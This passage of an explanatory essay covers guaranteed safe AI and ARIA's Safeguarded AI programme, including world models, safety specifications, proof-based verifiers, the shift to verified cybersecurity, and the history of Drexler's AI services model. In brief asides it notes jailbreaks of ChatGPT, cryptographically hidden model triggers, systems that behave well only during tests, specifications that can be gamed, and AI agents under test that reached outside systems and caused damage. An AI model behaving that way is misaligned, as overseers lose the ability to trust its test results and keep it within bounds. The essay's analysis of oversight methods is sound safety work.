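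A toy calculation shows how much this depends on the modellers judging their own uncertainty well. Suppose that every plan would succeed with probability 0.99 if the best-guess model were right, and that the worst-case probability falls by half a percentage point for each unit by which the plan disturbs the world. A plan that disturbs the world by 2 units is then guaranteed a 0.98 chance of success, and one that disturbs it by 40 units is guaranteed 0.79. If the threshold is 0.95, only the first plan passes. If the modellers are ten times more confident, so that the drop per unit is a tenth as large, the second plan's guarantee rises to 0.97 and it passes too. If they are six times less confident, the first plan's guarantee falls to 0.93 and neither passes.

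In this approach, mildness comes from how much the models disagree about large disturbances, and the training algorithm can optimize as hard as before. The commenter saw that the proposal depended mostly on this step, and pointed out that a strong search for policies would probably exploit any weakness in the theorem. If the method works, the commenter argued, it should be possible to demonstrate this in a minimal example where only mild policies pass. Dalrymple agreed and said that such a demonstration was on his list.

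The early roadmap included a toy "infra-Bayesian Super Mario". Two years later, the co-author who reviewed the explanation could find no sign of it, and called the complete lack of prototypes the main reason for not recommending such designs to policymakers. A reader who had studied with Kosoy for half a year had no idea what "infra-Bayesian Super Mario" could mean, and reported that Kosoy could not guess either. A later funding call from Dalrymple's programme asked for a demonstration in a video game. Until somebody produces one, how to define mild optimisation remains an open research question.

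### A gradual route

*Gaia Network*, a December 2023 proposal, pursues Dalrymple's aim in small steps. It would replace his single world model with a web of small ones, each tied to a particular farm, business or ecosystem. Each model would belong to a software agent that observes its subject, predicts what will happen, and recommends or takes actions. Users would choose among competing models of the same thing based on how well they predict. The network would start with ordinary probability and could add formal methods later.

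Its designers built a prototype, Fangorn, for land use. They worked with a conservation organisation in Colombia, used GPT-4 to turn experts' knowledge into a probabilistic program, and combined satellite images with reports from the projects to assess the land's condition. The prototype lacked some crucial parts of the full design, and they ran out of money before they could turn it into a product.

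This route needs no treaty, and a model that predicts harvests badly can soon be corrected by comparing its predictions with actual harvests. But that correction depends on repeated trials, which are impossible for a catastrophe that causes human extinction. The Gaia agents also observe, plan and act in one loop, so the proposal gives up the separation of these functions that made Dalrymple's design an open agency. The Gaia designers also acknowledged the risk that open competition among the agents would create pressure to turn them into AGIs.

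## Guaranteed safe AI and the UK's Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple's 2022 draft described a plan for a single enormous project. In May 2024, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse and fifteen colleagues, turned the plan's main parts into a method that engineers could apply to almost any system, from a code translator to a house-cleaning robot. The paper gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of designs that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier to provide a quantitative guarantee about an AI system's behaviour.

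At the UK's 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, four of the co-authors had learned how similar their plans were. They were Dalrymple, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the physicist Max Tegmark, and Stuart Russell, whose remark about human opinions had prompted Drexler's predictor of approval. Another co-author was Stephen Omohundro, whose papers on "basic drives" Bostrom drew on for his instrumental convergence thesis.

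In the acknowledgements, Dalrymple thanked Drexler for the open agency model and credited it with a "separation of concerns between specification, problem-solving, and solution-checking". In the tuberculosis project, the head of research specified the task, the planning models proposed solutions and the critics checked them. Guaranteed safe AI also keeps these jobs separate, but a proof or a calculated bound replaces much of the critics' judgement. The AI system can affect the world only through outputs that the verifier has approved.

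### Why tests were not enough

Developers mostly judge a new model by testing it and by paying people to attack it. Both methods find faults, but neither shows how many remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety rules within a day of its release. Someone could even use cryptography to give a model a hidden trigger that is almost impossible to find by testing.

Testing can give an estimate of how often a system fails. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without a failure probably fails less than once per million miles, and three million failure-free miles would make that about 95% certain. But the estimate holds only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to self-driving cars. A system that can recognise a test may also behave well only during the test.

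Dalrymple and his co-authors compared this with civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. The comparison is somewhat generous to their proposal, because steel is much easier to model than people. But it does show how a theory improves on a record of past successes, by letting an engineer calculate whether a bridge will carry a load it has never carried.

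### Three parts and their levels

The three parts do the same jobs as in the 2022 draft. The 2024 paper adds a reason for including a world model, which is that without one, a verifier can check only the relation between inputs and outputs, for example that a chatbot never prints a certain word. It can't check whether someone who follows the chatbot's advice comes to harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues ranked the ways of building each part by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The numbers in the table are the levels they assigned.

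| Part | Bottom of the scale | In between | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 1: a simulator that nobody can read; 2: a learned generator of causal models, which people test against known science; 3: causal models that experts audit in full; 4: models with a proof that they agree with the laws of physics | 5: none, because the specification has to hold in every possible world |
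| Safety specification | 0: none | 1: judges' intuitions; 2: plain-language rules that an AI interprets; 3: handwritten formal rules for limited properties; 4: logical rules in which neural networks recognise human concepts; 5: parts that AI writes and people audit; 6: handwritten rules for safety in general | 7: everything that people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 1–3: tests, from improvised to randomised; 4–5: automated searches for failures; 6–7: searches that would cover every input if they ran forever; 8: searches that show how much they have covered so far; 9: a reliable upper limit on the chance of failure | 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

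A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that people do not have to read the proofs, because a few hundred lines of handwritten code can check a proof of any length.

One system can have different levels in different parts. A self-driving car might have a very exact model of its own sensors and a loose one of pedestrians. But a high level in one part doesn't make up for a low level in another. For example, a short proof about an unreadable simulator doesn't make the simulator any easier to understand.

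People are the hardest thing to model, and an accurate model of a person would amount to AGI. The proposed alternative is a model that lists what each person might do, without probabilities, and a verifier that must confirm the system is safe in every listed case. This extends the idea of judging a plan by its worst case, which Dalrymple had adopted in 2022. The approach makes systems less useful. If every pedestrian might step into the road at any moment, a self-driving car may be provably safe only at very low speed.

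Goals in AI are usually stated as something to maximise, such as the number of paperclips, and a machine can always make another paperclip. A safety specification, by contrast, can be satisfied completely, after which the system has no reason to do more. Bostrom's hypothetical machine with the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips still kept working, because it was maximising the probability of success. A specification that requires only a probability above some threshold avoids this, although it may still allow a drastic plan that meets the threshold.

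### A guarantee over ten steps

Suppose that a controller adjusts the pressure in a vaccine factory's tank once a minute, and the forbidden state is a pressure above 100 units. The specification demands that the chance of reaching that state within ten steps stay below 1%. If the world model puts the risk at *p* in each step, and the steps are independent, then

P(forbidden state within *n* steps) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

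With *p* at 0.05%, the total risk over ten steps is about 0.5%, so the proof succeeds and the factory switches the controller on. If the true risk per step is 0.2%, the total is about 2%, twice what the specification allows. The proof contains no mistake, so a better proof checker would not have helped. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model, and in this case the model's value for *p* would be too low.

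Engineers who know they are unsure of the risk per step can put a range into the model. If they think the risk is between 0.03% and 0.2%, the verifier has to use 0.2%, and the proof correctly fails. Any range at or below 0.1% passes. The danger is a range that looks cautious but leaves out the true value.

In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues gave a rule for such errors. If the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step, the chance that it holds for all *n* steps is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1%, the chance that it fails somewhere in ten steps is at most about 1%. Adding the 0.5% that the verifier calculated gives an upper bound of about 1.5%, which exceeds the specification's 1% limit. To keep the total under 1%, ε can be no higher than about 0.05%, or one error in 2,000 steps.

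Someone has to estimate ε by comparing the model with the real tank, because no proof supplies it. By the same reasoning as for the car, 95% confidence in an error rate below one in 2,000 takes about 6,000 steps without an error. The factory therefore still has to test, but it tests the model instead of the controller. This reduces the testing needed if the factory wants to try fifty controllers, since one well-tested model serves for all of them.

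Risk also accumulates over time, so a risk of 0.05% per step adds up to about 39% over 1,000 steps. One proposal is to approve a system for a short period and then verify it again, which makes each proof easier. But a hundred consecutive approvals at 0.5% risk each still add up to about 39%. Renewal reduces the total risk only if something improves between approvals, for example if a monitor detects that the pressure no longer matches the model's predictions. For that case, the proposal includes a simple backup controller that can bring the system to a safe state, because switching off the controller can be dangerous, as in a moving car.

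### The main objections

Critics of Dalrymple's 2022 draft had doubted that people could model the world well enough, and the 2024 paper gave three replies to the same objection. First, a model can include its own uncertainty, so poor knowledge weakens a guarantee instead of making it false. Second, if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then the world must be one that somebody can model accurately. Third, every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

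The reply about uncertainty does not cover things nobody thought to include, which was already a weakness of the 2022 draft. The argument from dangerous AI is weaker than it looks, because a system's knowledge of the world may be spread over billions of parameters that nobody can read, while a verifier needs a description that people have audited. An attacker also needs only one plan that works, while the verifier has to cover every situation the controller might meet. The point about assumptions is fair, but a test on real roads includes whatever happens to be there, even things a model's makers left out, so the two methods miss different things.

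"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argued in its abstract that its approach was necessary. Its conclusion said only that the approach "may be necessary" and recommended funding it alongside testing and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. The paper also described a possible alternative, in which researchers would turn a trained system into readable rules and prove properties of those rules directly. It expressed doubt that this would usually be easier than modelling the world, but left the question open.

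The other major difficulty is writing the specification. Suppose it says that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who takes it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A substitute that is easier to measure may match people's judgement in ordinary cases but stop matching it once a capable system optimises for the substitute, which is known as Goodhart's law. The authors replied that almost every approach to safety needs some formal statement of what the system should do, and that AI can help to write one, for example by finding cases in which two candidate specifications disagree.

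DNA synthesis, one of their own examples, shows how much depends on the wording of a safety requirement. A machine that provably cannot print certain listed pathogens needs little more than a comparison of sequences, and they counted it among the easy early targets. They also described a much more ambitious system that would reject any sequence somebody could use to produce a pathogen or a toxic chemical, which requires a model of how molecules cause disease. They conceded that a perfect theory of physics would not supply this model, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics. Preventing the worst dangers tends to require broad guarantees like this one, but the proofs that engineers can already write tend to be narrow.

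Attackers have broken into some verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the chips they run on. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted proofs to cover every layer, from processors and sensors that reveal tampering to the programs that run on them. The proofs would then rest on assumptions closer to physics, but they would still assume that each chip was built to its design.

The remaining worry was that formal proofs demanded enormous amounts of expert work. The authors hoped to hand that work to an AI system trained only on mathematics and computer science, which would add theorems to a library and never act on the outside world. It would know too little about the world to seek power in it. They also expected verification to take less work over time, because developers can reuse a good specification and verifier for the next system but must repeat a thorough set of tests for every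 new model.

### Fifty-nine million pounds

*Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023) proposed combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public body that funds ambitious research, made this one of its original fields. Its Safeguarded AI programme started in mid-2024, with Dalrymple as director and a budget of £59 million, and will end in late 2027.

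The original plan centred on what ARIA called a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. An energy company, for instance, would not have talked to a powerful AI directly. It would have received a controller for its network with a proof attached. ARIA divided the work into three technical areas:

- Scaffolding, the languages and software in which people and AI systems could write world models, specifications and proofs.
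- Machine learning, the AI that would use those tools. ARIA reserved £18 million, almost a third of the budget, for a single non-profit organisation to develop it.
- Applications, in which teams would try the gatekeeper on problems such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page of June 2026 listed 22 teams in the theory part of the scaffolding, most of them at universities. Vanessa Kosoy, whose treatment of uncertainty Dalrymple had used in 2022, led one. Alessandro Abate, a co-author of the 2024 paper, led another at Oxford on certifying AI agents. Much of the rest was in category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures fit together, which Dalrymple's programme needed to join a model of a chip to a model of a power station.

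ARIA asked these teams for a single joint result, a definition of the new languages, about as long as a doctoral dissertation. Separate groups worked on the software, the interfaces people would use to inspect the AI's work, and the question of who decides which risks are acceptable. By late September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed at least seven of the 22 projects as closed, including Kosoy's, and at least eleven as active.

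### What ARIA changed, and why

From November 2025, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme went through a series of changes.

| When | Change | ARIA's reason |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Cancelled the £18 million machine-learning award and widened the tooling work | General AI models were improving faster than expected |
| Early 2026 | Dropped the second round of industrial applications and turned to cybersecurity | Powerful AI had become openly available, and the need in cybersecurity was more urgent |
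| By May 2026 | Dalrymple became Technical Advisor, and Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, became Programme Director | Dalrymple had laid the technical foundations and chose to move |
| May 2026 | Published a new thesis and a £20 million call for cybersecurity projects | Agreement on gatekeepers looked less likely |
| August 2026 | Moved the programme into a broader field called Trust Everything, Everywhere | A reorganisation of research, which left existing grants alone |

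In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why the award was cancelled. The winning team would have worked from early 2026 until the end of the programme. Shortly before applications closed, he told colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants. He now expected ordinary models from the big developers to gain most of the necessary abilities, because every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he had predicted. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they did not stop at once, and the chief executive agreed.

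The abilities that the 2024 paper had proposed to get from a narrow mathematical system were appearing in general-purpose models that also contain information about people, chemistry and hacking. This matters when the same models help write the world model and the specification, because a proof checker cannot test those against reality. It does not affect the validity of a finished proof.

The gatekeeper lost its purpose for a different reason. It made sense if developers kept their most dangerous systems private and offered the public only checked outputs. Explaining the turn to cybersecurity, ARIA wrote that faster progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A proof about one company's controller does not protect against a model that anyone can use without that controller. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann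 added that an international agreement on gatekeepers was now less likely to come in time, and that the programme would instead work on making society more resilient.

Dalrymple said in November 2025 that his conviction in the vision had not changed, but that tools for checking were now worth more than an AI system built to use them. As AI agents take on longer research projects, people need a way to oversee work they can't follow line by line. He also expected developers to train their models on the new tools, because a proof checker gives feedback that is hard to cheat. To pass, a program has to be correct in every case, not only in the cases somebody tested.

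Specifications can be hard to cheat, but cheating is still possible. For example, if a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Dalrymple's plan also means that a safety programme helps commercial laboratories train more capable models, though in a skill whose results other people can check.

Ammann's thesis still treats a related assumption, that leading models will "remain reasonably steerable through 2030", as an open question that her team was watching. The programme doesn't require anybody to trust AI agents blindly, but how much they can help depends on how reliable and well-intentioned they are. The new programme therefore relies partly on AI being trustworthy, which the 2022 draft tried to avoid for fear that nobody would learn to build such AI in time.

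### Why cybersecurity

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) call for cybersecurity projects responds to attackers' growing strength. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system famous for its security. The flaw let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it. Defenders have to secure every way in because an attacker needs only one.

ARIA argued that this advantage comes from the way people write software, and that proofs could remove it. An attacker who can only send bits through a wire has to find an input that makes the program do something its designers did not intend. If a proof shows that the program always stays within its specification, no such input exists. DARPA, the American defence research agency, had tested the idea in its HACMS programme, where verified software on real vehicles, including a helicopter with people aboard, withstood professional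 attackers. Kathleen Fisher, who led that programme, is now ARIA's chief executive.

Cybersecurity makes two of the three parts described in the 2024 paper easier, the world model and the specification. The world model has to cover a program, a processor and whatever can arrive over a network, but not human wishes or the spread of a disease. Many of the specifications are short, such as a rule that no message without the right key gets through. Dalrymple's favourite target in 2025 was a verified firewall for the power stations, water systems and air traffic control centres that now communicate over the internet instead of private wires.

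The narrower target leaves out most cybercrime by cost, since ARIA estimates that attacks of this pure kind account for 30% to 40% of the worldwide total. The rest relies on methods such as deceiving employees or corrupting a supplier, which no proof about a program prevents. A compiler can also make a correct program vulnerable when translating it for the machine, and manufacturers often describe their processors only in long documents that engineers interpret differently. ARIA therefore wants proofs to extend closer to the hardware.

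ARIA also decided to pay people to attack the components its teams had verified. In each eight-week cycle, a team has six weeks to build and verify a component. An independent group of attackers, which can watch the whole process, then has a week to break it. The team spends the last week reviewing the attackers' report and choosing its next target in discussion with ARIA. This is a sensible answer to the weakness of the tank example, because the attackers look for what the model omitted. They play the role of the critics in Drexler's design, here by looking for faults that a proof cannot show.

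### What a proof now costs

Verifying a program used to take far more work than writing it. seL4, an operating-system core that DARPA's programme used, has 9,300 lines of code and took about 27 person-years to verify, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. CompCert, a verified compiler, took about 100,000 lines of proof and six person-years of work.

AI could change this because finding a proof is hard and checking it is easy. Ammann's thesis gives particular weight to certificates, compact mathematical objects whose existence guarantees a property. Take the tank again. The target pressure is 80 units, and the gap is the distance between the actual pressure and the target. Suppose that the controller closes at least a tenth of the gap in every step, and that outside disturbances add at most 1 unit. Then

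next gap ≤ 0.9 × gap + 1

If the gap is 10 or less, the next gap is at most 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10. So a gap that starts at 10 or less never exceeds 10, and the pressure never passes 90. Checking that one inequality replaces a search through every possible future. For a neural network that controls a power grid, no person could write down the right inequality, but another network can learn a candidate and a small program can check it. The guarantee still depends on the model being accurate. If disturbances can add 3 units, the same reasoning allows a gap of 30, and the pressure could reach 110.

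The best figures in ARIA's call come from a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues. General language models had to write a program to meet each specification and prove it correct. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language built for verification, 44% in a verified form of Rust, and 27% in Lean, which mathematicians use.

Even at these rates, proofs would still take considerable human work. Suppose that a project consists of many equal tasks, that AI does its share instantly, and that people do the rest at the old speed. By Amdahl's law, the project goes 5.6 times as fast at the Dafny rate, 1.8 times at the Rust rate and 1.4 times at the Lean rate. At the Lean rate, 27 person-years of work would still take about 20. Newer models probably do better than those of 2025, but benchmarks supply the specification, and a large system is harder to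 verify than separate tasks because its parts depend on one another. ARIA itself noted that proof effort has scaled poorly with the size of the system.

ARIA is budgeting for a much larger reduction in effort. A team of two to four people gets six weeks for each component and, on average, up to £200,000 for computing. The seL4 work would have taken four people almost seven years. If teams can verify components that matter in six weeks, the effort required will have fallen by far more than the benchmark implies, and the cycle of attacks will show whether the proofs covered the right things.

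As proofs become easier to produce, the human work shifts to the specification. Ammann expects that people will mostly need to trust the specification and the assumptions around it, which they have to read closely. AI can help by listing unusual cases and hidden assumptions, but nobody has reported that deciding what a system ought to do has become comparably easier.

### Results so far

Some of the mathematics the theory teams have produced is directly relevant. Ammann's reading list includes an April 2026 paper by Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who both lead funded projects, on how to combine certificates for the parts of a system into one for the whole. An engineer would face this problem in extending the proof about one tank to an entire factory.

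ARIA's main programme page describes the findings of only one project, which belongs to the earlier round of industrial applications. A team from the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes they described, and identified where verified AI would be most useful. The team is now working with companies to test its tools, but it is still some way from having a controller with a proof running in a real supply chain.

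In cybersecurity, ARIA had planned to fund three to six building teams and one team of attackers, and it announced eight projects in 2026. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. Work was due to begin on 1 September, with the attackers' first reports expected in October. Another round of applications closed at the end of October.

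The tools will be open source, and ARIA expects their most important uses to come after the programme ends. Ammann has not worked out who will maintain them, or how a verified component can be used commercially without losing the evidence that made it trustworthy.

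## What outlasted the Future of Humanity Institute, and what was dropped

ARIA's programme has roots in Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Drexler wrote his 2019 report and Dalrymple was working when he published the Open Agency Architecture in December 2022. This line of work continued after the institute closed on 16 April 2024, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* came out the following month. By then, much of the 2019 model had already been dropped, and some of what remains in use would probably exist without Drexler's writing.

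### The end of the institute

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in the Faculty of Philosophy, its home within the university. From 2020 the Faculty stopped the institute from raising money or hiring, and in late 2023 it decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff.

The fullest account from the inside is the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, in which Sandberg (2024) described "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". He recalled that staff once had to read and write 308 emails before they could spend a small grant that the funder and the university had already approved. In 2018 Open Philanthropy donated £13.3 million, the largest donation in the Faculty's history at that time. Much of it remained unspent because the Faculty had little capacity to handle hiring and then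 froze hiring. The Oxford Times quoted Bostrom's summary, "death by bureaucracy", and his remark that most of the researchers were by then not philosophers.

Oxford has said little in public about the closure. In a statement to the philosophy blog Daily Nous, which a commenter copied into the LessWrong discussion *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, the university thanked the researchers and gave no reason for its "difficult decision". The journalist Tom Ough reported in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (November 2024) that, according to Bostrom, the university said it lacked the capacity to manage the institute.

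Former staff also blamed the institute. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his letter he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised him for putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg conceded the staff had put too little effort into university politics. In 2023 the university suspended Bostrom while it investigated an offensive email about race that he had sent in 1996 and since apologised for. That August it told him it did not consider him a racist. By Bostrom's account, it later said the email had nothing to do with the closure.

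The Global Priorities Institute, which also studies very large questions, survived in the same Faculty. This suggests that the Faculty objected less to the subject than to how Bostrom's institute worked, though nearly all the testimony comes from one side. Nobody in these accounts mentions Drexler's ideas as a cause of the closure.

### Where the authors went

Drexler and Dalrymple each had another base before the end.

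| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2011 | Drexler joins the institute |
| January 2019 | The institute publishes his report on AI services |
| 2020 | The Faculty freezes hiring and fundraising |
| 2021 | The institute's AI governance team leaves Oxford and becomes the independent Centre for the Governance of AI |
| December 2022 | Dalrymple posts the Open Agency Architecture |
| February 2023 | Drexler posts *The Open Agency Model* under the name of the Centre for the Governance of AI |
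| 2023 | Dalrymple sets out his research field at ARIA |
| Late 2023 | The Faculty decides to let the last contracts expire |
| April 2024 | The institute closes |
| May 2024 | *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives ARIA as Dalrymple's affiliation |
| 2025 | Drexler reprints his argument about collusion in his newsletter |

Sandberg gives the date as 2011. Drexler was also an academic visitor at the Oxford Martin School in 2015, and since that school had funded the institute, the two positions probably overlapped. In 2023, Drexler listed his affiliation as the Centre for the Governance of AI and the University of Oxford, although the centre had left the university two years earlier. He may have kept a post at each. In November 2024, Ough wrote that Drexler was still working on AI governance and strategy.

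Most of the ideas had therefore been taken up elsewhere before the institute closed. Drexler's second model came out under another organisation's name, and Dalrymple had taken his design to a public body that could fund it. The 2020 hiring freeze is more likely than the closure to have done harm, because it ended any chance of building a team in Oxford around the services model.

That chance had existed for almost two years. The institute was at its most crowded in October 2019, nine months after it published the report, and it had funding from Open Philanthropy. Sandberg wrote that staff could set up their own groups with wide autonomy. They formed groups for biosecurity, population ethics and AI governance, and later for the moral status of digital minds. He mentioned no such group for AI services, which he described as a strand of investigation by Drexler.

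The institute liked to develop neglected topics until they could survive elsewhere, as it did with AI governance. Allan Dafoe arrived in 2017 to start the governance programme, published a research agenda in 2018 and built what became the institute's largest team. His colleagues could carry on the work when the programme left Oxford, whereas Drexler had readers but no comparable team to continue his.

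No institution appears to have adopted the services model as a research programme since then, but the later designs did better. In 2023 an enthusiast surveyed what he called "safety-first cognitive architectures", systems that combine separate, restricted components so that people can follow and correct what the whole system does. He reported that the AI Objectives Institute and Protocol Labs were starting work on Dalrymple's architecture. He also included Conjecture, a company that planned to get very capable results from many human-like models with limited powers rather than one superintelligent model.

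The survey covered four designs, including his own, and he took their similarities as a sign that the shared intuitions were sound. This is weak evidence, since two of the four came from colleagues at the same institute.

### What happened to each idea

Drexler's influence is documented where someone credited him. Elsewhere there is only a resemblance, which is weak evidence of influence because in 2019 he was partly describing what engineers already did.

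| Idea in the 2019 report | Where it stood in late 2026 | Link to Drexler |
|---|---|---|
| Separate roles for proposing, checking and acting | Central to guaranteed safe AI, looser in commercial products | Dalrymple credits the 2023 version |
| Several independent critics | Companies use AI reviewers, mostly from their own family of models | Dalrymple found the argument convincing but preferred proofs |
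| Development separate from use | Normal for released models, but agents under test have reached outside systems | Common practice before 2019 |
| Bounded tasks | Most assignments end, but the agents have general abilities and often keep notes | Probably among the ideas that Dalrymple adapted |
| A separate model of human approval | Companies mainly use such models to train chatbots | Others built one first, and Drexler cited their work |
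| Agents as optional | General agents are leading products | Drexler defends a narrower claim |
| Security services that protect the world from dangerous AI | ARIA funds verified software and wider resilience | Resemblance |
| Compact learning systems extracted from untrusted AI | No later design in this line adopted the idea | None |

**Separated roles** are the best-documented case, but the credit to Drexler is modest. In their introduction, Dalrymple and colleagues named seven research agendas, by people such as Russell, Bengio and Tegmark, as central examples of their approach, and none is Drexler's. Dalrymple credits him in the acknowledgements for the 2023 open agency model, so the link to his 2019 report on Comprehensive AI Services is inferred from how his own ideas developed.

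Separate roles in commercial products have another obvious source. Programmers had reviewed one another's code for decades, so a company could think of giving this job to an AI system without a theory of superintelligence.

Drexler wanted plural, independent critics. Companies kept the AI reviewers but mostly dropped the independence. A reviewer from the same family of models is easier to use, and a company that asked a competitor's model to check its research would have to show the competitor that research. ARIA's hired attackers are closer to what Drexler wanted, because they benefit from breaking components that other teams have verified.

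Drexler presented the separation between development and use as existing practice, so its survival supports his description but doesn't show that his work had any influence. The separation has also become less clear now that companies use their newest models to build the next ones.

Dalrymple kept the idea of bounded tasks in a strict form, with time limits on the narrow systems. Commercial developers kept a weaker form, in which the agent eventually stops. Neither form limits what the system can do, and Drexler himself had given up that restriction by 2023.

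The institute was connected to work on models of human approval, but not through Drexler. Ough noted that Jan Leike spent time there before helping create reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that trains chatbots on people's ratings. Sandberg listed two 2017 papers from the institute on keeping a person involved while a system learns by trial and error. Drexler's report came later and used the 2017 research on learned approval as evidence.

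In 2023 Drexler claimed that his approval predictor now existed, but he did not address the separation he had asked for. Developers do train a separate model of people's ratings, but they use it mainly to shape the chatbot, not to reject bad plans. A chatbot that has learned to earn good ratings is a poor judge of its own plans, because it has also learned to miss whatever the raters tended to miss.

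In the abstract of his report, Drexler claimed that agents are one class of product among others, rather than a "natural or necessary engine of progress". General agents have since become the main tool of AI research at the leading companies, so they are now an engine of progress, even if nobody can prove that they were a necessary one. Drexler also claimed that strongly self-modifying agents would lose their practical value even as they became easier to build. That claim has held up better, because the companies have improved their models without such agents.

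**Security services.** In Section 32 of the report, Drexler argues for building strong defences before hostile superintelligent agents exist. ARIA's turn to cybersecurity and resilience has the same aim, but its method is known to come from DARPA's work on verified software for vehicles.

A 2020 paper by Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Sandberg, also at the institute, divided defence in depth against human extinction into prevention, response and resilience. ARIA's resilience work may have drawn on any of this work, or on none of it.

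What nobody has kept is Drexler's order of events, since ARIA's teams are building defences while attackers use similar models.

**Compact learning systems.** Section 30 of the report suggests that an AI system nobody trusts might still yield a good general learning method. People could extract that method in a compact form and use it to train new systems on data they choose. A very small program is attractive because it has little room for hidden knowledge or plans.

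Two later approaches look similar. Developers often train a small model on a large model's answers, and in 2023 Drexler pointed to research in which small specialised models trained this way did better than much larger ones. But the small model learns the large model's answers rather than its way of learning, so it may also copy the large model's faults. The narrow mathematical system that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed would also have limited what a powerful system knew, but ARIA cancelled the award that might have produced something like it. Developers have generally moved towards training models on as much human writing as they can get.

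### Drexler's work after the report

Drexler worked on other ideas after 2019 rather than defending the services model point by point. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers* include his 2021 report *QNRs: Toward Language for Intelligent Machines*. QNRs, or quasilinguistic neural representations, combine units as a sentence does, but with vectors in place of many of the words. Drexler expected future AI systems to use them to store, share and apply knowledge.

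A language model keeps most of its knowledge in billions of parameters, where individual facts are hard to find or correct. Drexler's proposal would move much of that knowledge to a store outside the model. A company using AI to plan drug trials could then correct a wrong dose once in the store, and every system that looked it up would get the new figure. The company could also give the system that books laboratories access to addresses and prices but not to the chemistry. Drexler's argument against collusion requires limiting the information each system has, and an external store would make that easier.

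The drawback is that people can't read vectors directly, which Drexler had already accepted in 2019 for communication between services. He has not resolved the conflict between making communication efficient and letting people inspect it, and it comes up again in his more recent writing on "large knowledge models."

Since the institute closed, Drexler has published mainly in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, where he often argues against treating AI as a kind of creature. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, he argued that people expect an intelligent system to protect itself because every intelligence they have known evolved, and animals that did not preserve themselves left no descendants. Developers select AI systems for how well they do tasks, so in his view intelligence need not come with a drive to survive.

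This restates the central argument of 2019, and it is a good reply to the claim that intelligence alone produces such a drive. It is less reassuring about harm, because a system can do damage during a task, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, without wanting anything for itself. Training by trial and error on long tasks could also favour persistence and gathering resources wherever they help to finish the job.

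The newer part of Drexler's work is about strategy. He wants to change the circumstances in which governments and companies act so that their own interests lead them towards good outcomes, an approach that a sympathetic reader calls "strategic judo". Drexler calls the goal "Paretotopian", after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Economists call a change that benefits somebody and harms nobody a Pareto improvement.

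The reasoning depends on diminishing returns. If two rival countries cooperated, advanced AI might make each of them ten times as rich. If one seized everything, it would become twenty times as rich and the other would have nothing. With even odds of winning, a country would have the same expected wealth whether it cooperated or tried to seize everything. But going from ten to twenty times as rich would benefit it much less than the first tenfold increase, and losing would be a disaster, so cooperation is the better choice. When there is little to share, the same country might find the gamble more tempting.

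The argument assumes that each government believes in the gains and doesn't expect the other to strike first. A government that expects an attack may prefer to strike first, even though both would be better off cooperating. Drexler's answer includes technology that lets rivals check specific facts about each other without revealing everything else, so they can verify each other's promises. He borrowed this idea from the institute's governance team, where Ben Garfinkel, Allan Dafoe and others had developed it in a 2020 paper under the name structured transparency.

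Drexler conceded a good deal to general models in 2023, but he hasn't entirely abandoned specialisation. By one reader's account, he now argues that small models working together could outcompete large ones on narrow tasks.

The most careful recent assessment, from 2025 or later, is by someone who has read Drexler on AI for more than a decade and discussed it with him. He recommends Drexler's work and finds many other views of the future hollow by comparison, but describes the writing as dense, abstract and prone to avoid certain questions. Some readers finish an article without knowing what it argued, while others reduce it to a simpler claim and reject that. He advises reading a whole article for the general picture, returning to particular passages, and then trying to work out the ideas again for oneself.

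His list of the questions that Drexler leaves largely open is more telling than the praise:

- When would people want agents, even if they had powerful systems that were not agents?
- What follows if only a few companies can afford to train the largest models?
- How might a world of very capable services go badly wrong?
- What technical or policy work would be most valuable?

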